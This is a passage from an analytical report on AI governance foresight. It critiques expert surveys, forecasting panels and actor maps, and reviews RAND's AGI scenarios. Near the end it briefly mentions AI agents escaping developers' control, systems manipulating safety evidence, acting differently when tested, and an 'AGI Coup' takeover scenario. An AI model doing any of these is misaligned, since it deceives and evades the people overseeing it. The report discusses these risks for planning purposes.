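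Judging by the low ratings, respondents seem to have taken "impact" to mean harm, or a threat to the order they were used to. If companies and governments treated AI as a global public good, the world would be very different from one in an AI arms race, yet cooperation scored only 0.13 for impact and strong international governance 0.15. A first breakthrough in the US, Europe or a close ally scored 0.20, against 0.66 for one in the Asia-Pacific region. Kilian and colleagues designed the scale to assess effects on security and stability, which probably encouraged respondents to read "impact" this way.

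If planners used these ratings to find critical uncertainties and choose scenarios, they would drop strong international governance as unimportant because respondents thought it would be safe.

The gap between the highest and lowest ratings within a dimension is closer than the average rating to what planners mean by impact, because it shows how much difference respondents thought the outcome would make. Ranking the dimensions by this gap almost reverses their order by average rating.

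| Dimension | Average impact of its conditions | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety risk | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Dominant type of risk | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Race dynamics | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| International governance | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Corporate safety governance | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Of the 14 dimensions, the two risk dimensions have the highest averages and the smallest gaps. The two governance dimensions have the lowest averages, but their gaps are among the five largest. The gap still measures danger more than change in general, but at least it compares one outcome with another.

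### What the likelihoods and correlations can bear

The likelihood ratings have a different fault. The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 1, but these ratings do. Respondents gave advanced AI a likelihood of 0.42 within 20 years, 0.66 in 20 to 40 years, and 0.43 after more than 40 years, which add up to 1.51. The ratings for the four kinds of developer add up to 1.99.

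The survey's design partly explains this. Respondents rated each condition independently, and Kilian and colleagues described the task to them as ranking, not prediction. The definitions also overlap slightly, since the first period ends in 2040 and the second begins in 2035. But the paper reports the ratings as percentages, and a reader could easily take "66 percent" for a probability. Dividing each figure by 1.51 makes them sum to 100% (28%, 44% and 28%), but this assumes that respondents overstated all three in the same proportion.

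The problem grows when the researchers score a pair of conditions by averaging their two ratings. Artificial general intelligence has a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive transition 0.55, so the pair gets 0.53. But a pair of conditions cannot be more likely than the less likely of the two. If these ratings were probabilities, the joint probability would be between 0.06 and 0.51, and would be 0.28 if the two conditions were independent.

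An algorithm then sorted 1,120 such pairs into groups with similar scores, and the researchers turned the results into four scenarios:

- **Balancing Act.** Countries turn inward and AI develops slowly.
- **Accelerating Change.** Powerful companies and competing blocs move faster than institutions can manage.
- **Shadow Intelligent Networks.** Many simple systems become capable by interacting.
- **Emergence.** A secretive programme outside the West achieves a fast takeoff before 2042, during an arms race.

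Grouping by score puts together conditions that people rated similarly, whether or not one would lead to another, so it is unsurprising that Emergence contains so many of the most feared conditions.

The paper also reports correlations between dimensions, some nearly perfect, such as 0.993 between race dynamics and type of developer. But Kilian and colleagues averaged the ratings of the conditions within each dimension before calculating these correlations. Averaging someone's ratings for slow and fast takeoff removes most of what that person thinks about takeoff, and may leave little except a habit of giving high or low numbers. Because the same people rated every dimension, those habits alone could make the averages correlate. The coefficients are therefore poor evidence that arms races and particular types of developer occur together in the world. To their credit, the researchers published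 every average and definition, which allows others to find these faults.

### The European Policy Delphi

A Policy Delphi is a version of the Delphi method designed to bring out disagreements about policy rather than produce a consensus. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran one on European AI governance in 2024. They invited 203 experts, of whom 22 answered the first round and 19 the second. The panel totaled 29 people, mostly academics, think-tank and NGO staff, and officials from the European Commission and Parliament. Only two people from industry answered the first round, and one answered the second.

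In the first round, the panel rated how probable and how desirable various developments were on five-point scales. In the second, they answered questions about specific policies. Ojanen and colleagues did not send the full first-round results back to the panel, and they let new people join the second round to get as many views as possible. Only 12 people took part in both rounds. The study is therefore closer to two linked surveys than to a conventional Delphi, and it cannot show whether experts changed their minds after seeing what others thought.

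Its main finding is a gap between what experts want and what they expect. Of those surveyed, 86% considered robust global governance by the end of the decade desirable, but only 28% thought it likely. 81% expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, and nobody considered that desirable. Rating probability and desirability separately avoids the confusion in the 2022 survey, where a low rating could mean either that little would change or that the change would be welcome.

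80% of the panel opposed continuing to rely on industry self-regulation, and 84% thought adequate enforcement resources were important for keeping the EU's AI Act up to date. Few panel members came from industry, so this agreement is weak evidence of what companies would accept. The experts were more divided on whether the EU should regulate chips and computing power directly, with 58% in favour and 21% against. They also disagreed about whether other countries would copy the EU's rules and whether international cooperation should focus on the most advanced systems. The deeper division was in their written comments, where some worried mainly about harms to society in the next few years and others about long-term threats to human survival, although their numerical estimates of the risk were similar.

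Ojanen and colleagues counted a high consensus when at least 80% of answers fell on two neighbouring points of the scale. The question of whether governments would severely restrict larger AI models on safety grounds in the next few years met that threshold because 41% of the panel answered "unlikely" and 41% were neutral. But someone who gives a neutral answer may think the odds are even, have no idea, or dislike the question, so this kind of consensus is a weak basis for treating a matter as settled and leaving it out of the scenarios.

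The researchers later counted the lack of severe restrictions as support for the panel's expectation. But the question did not define "severely", so people could argue about the answer indefinitely.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to ask questions whose answers can be checked against later events. Since 2025, it has repeatedly surveyed the same group, which includes more than 300 experts, 60 "superforecasters" with outstanding forecasting records, and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the project as a way to map what these groups believe about AI and why.

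The ninth survey, in May and June 2026, bears most directly on governance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, rising to 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. People who expected early action pointed to new enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act and to the AI company Anthropic's decision to withhold a model voluntarily, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others thought voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary, or that governments would regulate how people use AI rather than its release.

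Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that this did not count because the models were already public. The decision follows the question's precise wording, which makes the forecast testable. But a company deciding whether to prepare for government intervention would probably have counted the suspension.

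The panel also made forecasts for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end.

| Median expert's forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
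| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Experts also gave about a 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. When they did not assume rapid progress, they expected the number of authoritarian states in the top ten to stay about the same.

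These paired forecasts are much more informative than a rating of 0.88 because they specify an outcome, a date and how much the outcome depends on the factor. Someone can disagree with the $70 billion figure and explain why.

### Why impact ratings resist testing

People can check probabilities if they have enough of them. When a weather service forecasts a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about seventy. Impact ratings have no equivalent test because impact is a difference between two futures. For some outcome *Y*, such as the number of people harmed, the impact of an arms race is

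*Y*(with an arms race) − *Y*(without one),

and only one of those futures will happen. If the US and China race and a disaster follows, historians will be able to count the victims, but they will still have to guess how many people would have died if the two countries had cooperated. Medical researchers have the same problem with any single patient and solve it by comparing large groups. Nobody can compare a hundred histories of advanced AI.

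The effect of one factor may also depend on the state of any other, and the 14 dimensions in the 2022 survey form 91 pairs. Suppose two experts agree that an arms race would have an impact of 0.9 if takeoff is fast and 0.3 if it is slow. The first thinks a fast takeoff has an 80% chance, so she rates an arms race at 0.78. The second puts the chance at 20% and rates it at 0.42. The survey would record a large disagreement about arms races, although the two disagree only about takeoff.

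Wording changes the answers too. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by RAND, describe a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, it was 2116. The two questions differ in meaning, since the second also depends on whether anyone deploys the machines, but few people would expect that to add 69 years. Even when the definition stays the same, different framings can move estimates by 10 to 15 years. (Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and RAND staff then checked and revised it.)

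Researchers can misread their own wording as well. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of its expert panel, first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what share of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of events. An expert could answer 23% while being sure that most panellists would not choose it. The institute corrected the text after readers pointed out the difference.

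Finally, a published judgement can change what it describes. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry planned around. A warning can also help prevent what it warns about. If experts rate the misuse of AI as a grave threat and governments tighten safeguards as a result, serious misuse may never happen. The rating would then look exaggerated, even though it had the effect the experts wanted.

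### Disagreement and uncertainty

An average also hides whether experts disagree with one another or are each unsure. Suppose every member of one panel gives an event a 50% chance, while in a second panel half say 5% and half say 95%. Both panels average 50%, so the factor would appear at the same point on a planner's chart in either case.

A little algebra separates the two. If *pᵢ* is the probability that expert *i* gives and *p̄* is the panel's average, then

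*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) + variance of *pᵢ*.

The left side is the total uncertainty in the panel's average. The first term on the right is each expert's own uncertainty, and the second is the disagreement between experts.

| Panel | Total | Within experts | Between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone says 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half say 5%, half say 95% | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.2025 |

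Members of the first panel know they are uncertain, so planners can reasonably look for new evidence or choose a policy that works either way. Members of the second panel hold conflicting theories. Planners should ask each camp for its reasons and write a separate scenario that each would recognise, because a compromise between them might seem absurd to everyone.

Real panels often resemble the second. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 question about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or higher, and another quarter at about 30% or lower. The range is wider still on catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that its experts estimated a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. It contrasts this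 with a 25% figure from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which it describes as his estimate of the chance of human extinction within a few decades. Extinction is a much worse outcome than the one the experts were considering, so the real disagreement is larger than the gap between the two numbers.

The 2022 survey reports averages, with some charts of how widely answers varied. Ratings varied more among respondents who said they had only basic knowledge. Respondents did not state how confident they were in their own ratings, so we cannot tell from the results whether a wide spread reflects a shared lack of knowledge or disagreement between confident groups.

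### Partial remedies

Conditional forecasts do the most to improve impact ratings. Researchers ask for a specific outcome if a factor turns out one way and then if it turns out another, rather than asking how important the factor is. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with slow and rapid progress. Brandt and Segal also tied factors to an outcome in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a survey for the Council on Foreign Relations. They asked foreign policy experts how the most advanced AI's abilities, and the governance that might develop around it, would affect the global order.

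Researchers can check such forecasts for consistency before the outcomes are known. The institute's experts gave a catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030 and 2% by 2050 when the question did not specify how fast AI would progress. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the first figure would imply a 24% chance of rapid progress and the second 25%. This check is rough because progress could also be moderate and medians do not combine exactly. The answers fit together well, but that does not show they are accurate.

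Even a good conditional forecast does not isolate the effect of its condition. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of asking what will happen to the economy if the Democrats win an election. The person asking usually wants to know what the victory would cause, but a forecaster must also consider what else would tend to be true if the Democrats won. Likewise, experts may think that catastrophe is less likely if the great powers sign an AI treaty partly because they would sign one only if relations were already good. The treaty itself might do little. Experts can forecast the risk both with and without a treaty, but only one of those forecasts can be checked, because the powers will either sign or not.

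Nearer milestones provide results sooner. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* describes an early example, in which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington combined crowd forecasts for the next five years with three scenarios of technological competition between the US and China. If short-term forecasts start to match one scenario, planners can give it more attention. Sarma and colleagues propose triggers for reconsidering a plan, such as AI systems independently completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. But they also caution that people who predict next year's test scores well may be poor at predicting how society will change over decades. Milestones also test only how likely a scenario is, not how much it would matter.

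Ranges are more informative than single numbers. A planner can use the three dates for a government restriction, 2028, 2030 and 2034, to see how soon it might come and how long it might take. If experts give 50% ranges for many questions, researchers can later check whether about half the results fell inside them.

It also helps to use a scale that people understand. In its first survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to compare AI's effect on society by 2040 with the effects of past technologies, and the median expert chose "technology of the century". Most people can argue about that more easily than about the difference between 0.7 and 0.8. The institute repeated the question about a year later, as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains, so it can also track how opinions change.

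Sensitivity analysis shows whether errors in the ratings would affect the scenarios. Planners change the ratings or the way they combine them, then check whether the same factors still rank highest. The 2022 survey would fail this test because international governance ranks thirteenth of the 14 dimensions by average impact but fifth by the gap between its conditions, so whether it gets into the scenarios depends on the measure used. When the leading factors stay the same under every reasonable method, planners can worry less about the exact numbers, although the test cannot detect an error that all the raters share.

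Published reasons can reveal when people who seem to disagree have answered different questions. The Policy Delphi had a comment box under every item, and the comments showed a division over near-term and long-term risks that was not visible in the scores. Sharing reasons doesn't always lead to agreement, though. Sarma and colleagues describe a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially after debating AI risk for months. Even so, planners can learn from such a debate which assumptions separate the two groups, and build scenarios from them.

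### The dispute over probabilities

The Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations declined to say how likely their scenarios are, while the French school calculates a probability for each of its own. There are reasonable arguments for both approaches.

Opponents argue that the numbers would be largely invented. Nobody has a record of predicting the arrival of human-level AI, because it is a single event. Sarma and colleagues rate predictions of specific dates as a weak signal for this reason, and recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around one estimate. They point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Probabilities can also lead officials to prepare for the most likely future and neglect the rest, especially if that future is also the most comfortable.

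Another objection is that adding detail to a scenario makes it more vivid but less likely. If a scenario fixes ten independent factors, each in a state with a 60% chance, the whole combination has a chance of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A probability is therefore useful only for a broad class of futures, such as all those with a fast takeoff.

Supporters reply that planners who cannot prepare for every scenario already judge likelihood when they choose between them. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to focus on futures that are plausible, consequential and challenging, and calling a future plausible is already a vague judgement of probability. If officials write down a probability, others can challenge it and later compare it with events. Changes in estimates between surveys are also informative. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey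 to 2047 in the 2023 survey, and the review treats the general shift towards earlier dates as a much stronger signal than any particular year.

The supporters have the better argument when someone must divide a budget, but a decision often needs less precision than either side assumes. If a preparation costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth buying, on average, when the probability of the danger is greater than *C*/*L*. Suppose a ministry is considering a £20 million emergency plan that would prevent £2 billion of damage, so the threshold is 1%. If experts' estimates of the probability range from 5% to 60%, the plan is worth buying whichever expert is right. If the plan cost £600 million, the threshold would be 30%, and the ministry would need to find out why the experts disagree before it decided.

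*L* is itself an estimate of impact, so it has the same problems as other impact estimates. Officials usually know the cost of a plan much better than the damage it would prevent, so they can also calculate how much damage it would have to prevent to justify its cost. At a cost of £20 million and a probability of at least 5%, the plan pays for itself if it would prevent more than £400 million of damage. Experts who could not agree on whether the true figure is £1 billion or £10 billion may still agree that it is more than £400 million.

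## Which actors shape advanced AI and what gives them power

A ministry can correctly judge a danger and the harm it could cause, but its plan can still fail if it depends on chips, data or cooperation that someone else controls. Planners draw actor maps to identify these people and institutions in advance. The first step, deciding whom to include, is difficult because most of the important actors are organisations whose members disagree.

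### Deciding who goes on the map

An actor belongs on the map if it might realistically make a decision that would change a determining factor or settle whether a proposal works. The list of actors therefore depends on the question. A map for an international AI treaty needs foreign ministries, while one for a limit on new data centres needs town councils and electricity companies.

Planners also have to decide how finely to divide actors, since a government, one of its ministries and a single official can all be actors. A sensible rule is to split an organisation when its parts want different things and at least one part can act alone or block the others by itself.

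The US government easily meets this test. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June the federal government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Congress had not passed a federal AI law by October, while California had passed its own. No single position on AI regulation would describe all of these bodies.

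Political parties are also divided internally. In June 2025, Senate Republicans were seeking a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that the Republicans Josh Hawley and Marjorie Taylor Greene opposed the plan, as did the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, and that 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republican, asked Congress to drop it. A map that treated the Republican Party as a single actor would have hidden the votes that the plan's opponents had the best chance of winning.

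Companies publish less about their disagreements, but their rules show who has a formal say. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Staff can read unredacted risk reports and report violations anonymously but have no vote. Someone who wants to change the policy needs to know these roles, which an actor map with a single entry for "Anthropic" would leave out.

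Splitting an actor into several adds work, because each actor may have power over every other. A map of *n* actors has *n*(*n* − 1) such relationships to judge, which is 90 for ten actors and 870 for thirty. Planners can start with a few large actors and split only those whose internal divisions could change the answer. They should also watch for uneven detail, since Western planners usually know far more about disputes in Washington than in Beijing, and their maps can make China look more united than it is.

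### The main actors

Frontier developers decide what to train, what to release and which safeguards to add. Anthropic has proposed that a company must train very large models to count as a frontier developer, and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A regulator could check these figures, although a secret state project would not report them.

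Developers depend on suppliers of capital and chips. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), cites estimates that the US government spent $4.5 billion on AI in one year, while Microsoft alone expected to spend $80 billion in its 2025 fiscal year. Private investors therefore have great influence over how fast AI develops, and they may withdraw if AI earns too little. Taiwan dominates advanced chip manufacturing, mainly through the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company.

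The US and Chinese governments have legal authority over the developers on their territory, and both try to shape the industry beyond their borders. The US restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that China has put billions into subsidies to catch up.

Middle powers have less influence than these two governments but can still decide particular questions. Pavel and colleagues point out that the US does not control the whole chip supply chain, so it cannot keep chips from its rivals without help from allies such as Japan and South Korea. The European Union has a large market and its own AI law, but companies elsewhere develop most frontier AI. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, notes that large technology companies have repeatedly threatened to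 withdraw services from whole regions during negotiations. Such a threat is strongest where customers have no good alternative.

Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test models and report on their risks. Voters choose governments and sometimes decide directly whether a company may build a data centre.

### Sources of power and how to observe them

People often call an actor powerful without saying why. Such claims are easier to check when planners name a source of power and an observable sign of it.

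| Source of power | Observable sign | What the sign can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability lead | Months by which a developer's best model is ahead of its rivals' on the same tests | Unreleased models |
| Computing power | Number of advanced chips in use; data centres in satellite images | What the owner uses them for |
| Money | Annual spending on AI, and how long it could continue without new investors | Sudden changes in investors' confidence |
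| Legal authority | An order that has made another actor stop or change course | Court challenges to the next order |
| Control of a bottleneck | Time a customer would need to replace the supplier | Stockpiles and smuggling |
| Access to information | Models, documents and staff that an actor can consult, and its right to publish | Whether anyone acts on what it publishes |
| Public legitimacy | Election results, and compliance with unpopular decisions | Opinion shifts after an accident |

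Capability is probably the easiest of these to overrate. Pavel and colleagues say it is unclear whether leading in AI brings a lasting geopolitical advantage, because a country that follows quickly may get most of the benefits. Another RAND report uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead that becomes lasting, self-reinforcing dominance. Planners therefore need to ask how long a lead will last and whether the leader can turn it into money, chips or military strength before others catch up.

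A source of power also works only against some actors. Anthropic presumably knows much more about its models than any government department, but that knowledge did not prevent the June suspension. The company depends on the state for some kinds of protection. In explaining the changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) cites a RAND finding that a developer would probably need help from the national security community to stop the most capable state hackers.

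The best evidence of power is a case in which one actor made another change its behaviour, but some power leaves no such evidence. A company may abandon a product because it expects a ban, and an observer would see only that the government had done nothing. Planners should ask people inside the company why it dropped the product before they mark the government as weak.

### Stated goals and goals inferred from conduct

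Companies and governments publish their goals, but they have reasons to choose flattering ones. Planners can also infer an actor's goals from what it pays for, what it gives up, and what it does when two of its goals conflict. The stated and inferred goals often differ, and a map should record both.

Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is a good example. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it replaced this with separate lists of what it would do regardless of other companies and what it recommended for the whole industry. It said it could not commit to following the second list alone. (It had issued three further versions of the policy by the end of May.)

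Anthropic said it eased its safety restrictions because, if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive made a similar argument to TIME. The company also said tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation.

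The February policy still promised that Anthropic would delay, if necessary, in two cases. The first was if Anthropic had, or was about to have, a highly capable model and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon match it. The second was if it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model was able to contain catastrophic risks, in which case Anthropic would delay until its own safety measures were at least as good.

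These promises fit a company that sees safety as a Stag Hunt and wants assurance about its rivals. But a company that cared mainly about keeping up with its rivals would also have dropped the original promise. The best way to tell these explanations apart would be to see what Anthropic does once one of its conditions is met. That may never happen, because Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions apply and expects that it will often lack the information to be sure.

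Whatever Anthropic's motives, the decision showed how much power competitors have over it. A planner who had assumed the pause promise would not change would have expected the company to slow down in a situation where it now says it might not.

Anthropic's position on state laws can also be interpreted in more than one way. In May 2025, Albergotti reported that the company was lobbying against a federal bill that would stop states from regulating AI. That September, it backed a Californian safety law but said federal rules would be better, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic was offering Congress its own draft bill, which would override some state laws.

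Under the draft, the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster, meaning damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend a model.

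Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) presents Anthropic's draft bill as an attempt to concentrate power in one agency of a fairly friendly government. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", but weaker than a competing bill in the House of Representatives. Anthropic can reply that its view has not changed, because it said in June that states should keep their full authority "absent a strong federal law". That reply depends largely on whether the draft counts as strong. Planners could compare the draft with the state laws it would replace, and see whether Anthropic would support the tougher House bill.

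The clause about other agencies suggests that Anthropic had another goal. Four months after the government forced it to suspend its models, the company proposed that any future suspension should go through a judge. This inference is based on the timing, and Anthropic may have wanted such a rule anyway. Congress has not passed the draft, so it has not changed anyone's legal power.

Lobbying budgets are useful evidence of how much an issue matters to an actor. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The increase shows that the company cares more about federal policy than it did, or feels more threatened by it, but does not show what the company asked for.

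### How quickly a map goes out of date

An actor map from January 2026 would have needed several more corrections by the end of the year. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools much like those its own risk staff use. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the company can still remove information in a few categories, including customer data and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks those removals were justified.

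This gave METR more information and a stronger right to publish, but no authority to stop a model. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have legal authority, while METR is there by invitation. Anthropic's draft bill would narrow this gap by requiring evaluators to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

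Evaluators also differ too much to share one entry in an actor map. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR is the only organisation at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. At the lowest level, groups such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio need the company's permission to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has also promised to bring evaluators inside the company, and that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, have signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations. These promises don't change any actor's power until the evaluators have access and the right to publish.

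METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot, run before these announcements, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. Planners who rely on press coverage will tend to record such access late.

Local voters can also gain power that an older map would not show. One town has little power over a company that can build elsewhere, but if enough towns refuse data centres, land and electricity become a bottleneck. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent at least $90,000 in the past year promoting data-centre development in California.

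Opposition to a data centre is weak evidence about what people want from AI policy. Someone who objects only to its effect on electricity bills might accept a data centre whose owner paid for its power station. A planner should therefore not count every opponent as a supporter of a law on catastrophic risks.

Changes like those at Anthropic and METR happen too fast for planners to keep up with through an annual review. They can instead date every entry and list the events that would make them revisit it, such as a new law, a forced suspension or a broken promise.

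### Who gains power in RAND's eight futures

A map of the present can also mislead because the same resource may be worth much more in one future than in another. Pavel and colleagues explore this in eight scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI). They drafted scenarios from existing research and revised them after discussing them with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers in 26 interviews. They chose futures with extreme consequences over the most likely ones.

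One axis is whether a single actor leads AGI development or several compete closely. The other is whether AGI strengthens the US, strengthens its adversaries, or weakens both, or whether its development stops.

| Scenario | Who develops AGI | Who gains power | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several actors | The US and its allies | They adopt AGI quickly and jointly restrict access to chips |
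| Cold War 2 | Several actors | China, which draws level with the US | Both can afford to build AGI; most others cannot |
| The Wild Frontier | Many actors | Companies, criminals and other non-state groups | AGI is cheap and easy to copy |
| The Corked Bottle | Several actors, under restrictions | Nobody clearly | A treaty follows an accident, but the US and China evade it |
| The New '90s | The US | The US government and American companies | They have a lead of more than a year and the chips to keep it |
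| Authoritarian Advantage | China leads in using it | China | Surveillance and robots help it control and reorganise society |
| The AGI Coup | A few companies | AI systems | People depend on systems that coordinate and pursue their own goals |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | The US is ahead | Nobody clearly | China fears permanent decline and may threaten force over Taiwan |

Control over chips is decisive in the scenario The New '90s, where American export restrictions may hold China back. It gives little power in The Wild Frontier, because the restrictions fail and other manufacturers catch up. Anyone who gives chip suppliers great power on an actor map is therefore assuming that advanced AI will remain expensive. In Authoritarian Advantage, China wins by using AI throughout society, so a map that measures power only by who has the best model would understate China's strength. Planners who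 test a proposal in several scenarios need a separate map for each scenario.

The scenarios' labels are less reliable than their narratives. Pavel and colleagues classify The Corked Bottle as a future where development has halted, but in the narrative both governments secretly continue it. Mushroom Cloud Computing is in the same category, though its narrative ends with the risk of war and doesn't show development stopping. The researchers also acknowledge that their axes affect each other, since cheaper training would both spread AGI and make American dominance harder.

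The second axis measures every outcome by its effect on the US and its adversaries. This makes sense for American policymakers, but middle powers appear mainly as allies, markets or places to fight over. A Japanese or Brazilian planner would need to ask how each future would affect their own country. Pavel and colleagues also note that they interviewed mainly AI experts, who may have paid more attention to technical causes than to other causes.

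### Whether AI systems belong on the map

In The AGI Coup, AI systems become the dominant geopolitical actor. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that some AI systems already count as actors. In their view, something functions as an actor when others must organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass or override it. They add AI as a fourth actor to the balance between people, the state and enterprises, but do not claim that it is conscious or should have legal rights.

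They describe five kinds of power that all four actors can use.

| Kind of power | What it involves | How AI might exercise it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Providing or withholding resources | Buying goods without human approval |
| Epistemic | Controlling data and what people accept as fact | Generating data and drawing conclusions from it |
| Narrative | Shaping opinion and how people interpret facts | Choosing what appears in a social media feed |
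| Authoritative | Commanding others who accept one's legitimacy | Making a diagnosis that a hospital follows |
| Physical | Using force or controlling movement | Operating robots or infrastructure |

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think AI's power is now most obvious in the epistemic and narrative categories. Their list is more useful for studying how AI affects society than for studying who controls AI development, because it has no separate category for computing power or a capability lead.

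The case for including AI systems is strongest when people depend on them. If a bank's fraud detector freezes an account before any employee sees the case, a map that shows only the bank leaves out the system that made the decision. Over time, organisations redesign their procedures around such systems and may lose the staff who could work without them. Switching the system off is then still possible in theory, but very expensive.

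AI systems also belong on a map of actors, because frontier developers plan for the possibility that these systems might work against them. Anthropic intends to use AI to search its development records for worrying behaviour by "insiders (both human and AI)". Its policy also warns that very capable systems might manipulate the evidence that researchers use to judge their safety. CNA's report on the draft bill mentions recent security incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control.

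On the other hand, the definition is very broad. It would cover traffic lights, since drivers organise their behaviour around them, treat a red light as an instruction and cannot easily override it, but nobody would put them on an actor map. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also list qualities that distinguish AI actors, such as being opaque even to their designers and hard to remove from the institutions that use them. These would exclude traffic lights, but they are matters of degree, so planners would still have to decide where to draw the line.

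Some of their examples also suggest that the power remained with people. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to assign school grades, then abandoned it after a public outcry. Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that had marked down applications from women. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues stress that the owners had to remove these systems because neither could explain or reform itself, but owners who can remove a system still have power over it.

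Listing AI as an actor could also help its owners avoid blame. If a map shows that "AI" refused someone a benefit, readers may overlook the ministry that bought the system and set its rules. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues accept that AI borrows its legitimacy from the people and institutions that use it, and leave open who should be accountable when it causes harm.

The division into four actors is too coarse for most governance questions. It allows for differences among AI systems, but it places each nonprofit or university in one of the other groups according to who funds it and whom it answers to. METR would then have no separate place, although much of its value comes from being independent of both governments and developers.

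A narrower test would work better for most maps. Planners can give an AI system its own entry if it might pursue a goal its operator does not share and the operator could not quickly stop it. Otherwise, they can list the system in the operator's entry as a source of power and note who depends on it. By this test, AI systems need their own entries in The AGI Coup and the British Take-Off scenario, but not in The New '90s, where people keep control.

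Planners would then have to fill in the system's goals. Its own statements about them are poor evidence, because developers train models to give acceptable answers. Its behaviour in tests is better evidence, but a capable system may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Planners would therefore depend heavily on evaluators who can also see how the system behaves in ordinary use.

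## Calculating with power and goals

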